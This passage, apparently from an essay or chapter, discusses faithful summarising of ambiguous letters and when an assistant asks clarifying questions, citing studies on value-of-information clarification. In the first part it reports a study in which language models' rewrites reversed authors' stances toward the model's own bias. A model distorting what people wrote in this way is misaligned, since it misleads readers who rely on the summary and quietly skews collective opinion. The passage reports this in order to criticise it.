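A summary also has room for more than one label. Suppose the parent writes to the council: "Please keep the charge, because my daughter can breathe. But my brother's shop needs help before winter." The label "favour" would be correct but would leave out the request for help. "The writer has mixed feelings about the charge" would leave out the request to keep it. "Wants the charge kept, and asks for help for a shop that is losing trade" includes both requests and is still short.

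The summary should be as definite as the letter. If the parent asks the council to keep the charge, the summary should state that request plainly. If the parent never takes a side, the model shouldn't pick one, because it might keep picking the same side across many letters. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* found that language models' rewrites reversed an author's apparent stance more often on topics where the model was biased, and mostly in the direction of the bias. If summaries have the same fault, a council officer who reads only one can't notice it.

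Sometimes the office must still send the letter to one of two teams. A model can choose a single reading for that purpose, as long as the full summary goes with the letter and the team can send it back.

### Acting on a user's request

An assistant can ask the user what they want, whereas a program labelling old posts can't ask their authors. Suppose a user writes at length about a job offer and then says, "Can you write the reply?" The assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user wants to accept. If the right letter is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, writing an acceptance is worth 0.6 on average. If asking reveals what the user wants, and the time and annoyance subtract 0.1, asking is worth 0.9.

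If the user can easily correct a wrong draft, it may be better to write first than to ask. Suppose a correction reduces the value of the result by 0.2. The draft would need correcting 40% of the time, so the expected value of drafting immediately would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, slightly more than that of asking. But if the assistant is going to send the letter itself, the user may have no chance to correct it, and asking is clearly better.

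*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on this principle. It lists what the user might want, estimates how much an answer would improve the result, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant asked less when users could easily correct it. GPT-5.4-mini with an ordinary reasoning prompt asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low". All the users were simulated by language models.

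*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar idea with 76 people, who tried to get an image generator to reproduce a reference picture. The researchers trained an assistant to ask about the missing details that mattered most. In a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, for example, the wood of the table may matter more than the food. The trained assistant helped people match the picture better, with fewer questions and in less time, than the same assistant did before training.

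In both studies, the user had a definite goal that questions could uncover. Someone who is torn about a job offer may not have one. If the assistant asks "Do you want to accept?", the user may not know, and the assistant still won't know which letter to write. It could instead ask whether the user wants a draft of each reply or help deciding, since people can often say what kind of help they want before they have made up their minds.

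Pressing a torn user for a yes or no can also produce an answer that won't last. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the answer would depend on what the user had in mind at that moment, so a user who says "yes" just after discussing the salary might say "no" after discussing the commute. The assistant can reasonably draft an acceptance based on that "yes", but it should leave the user to send it.
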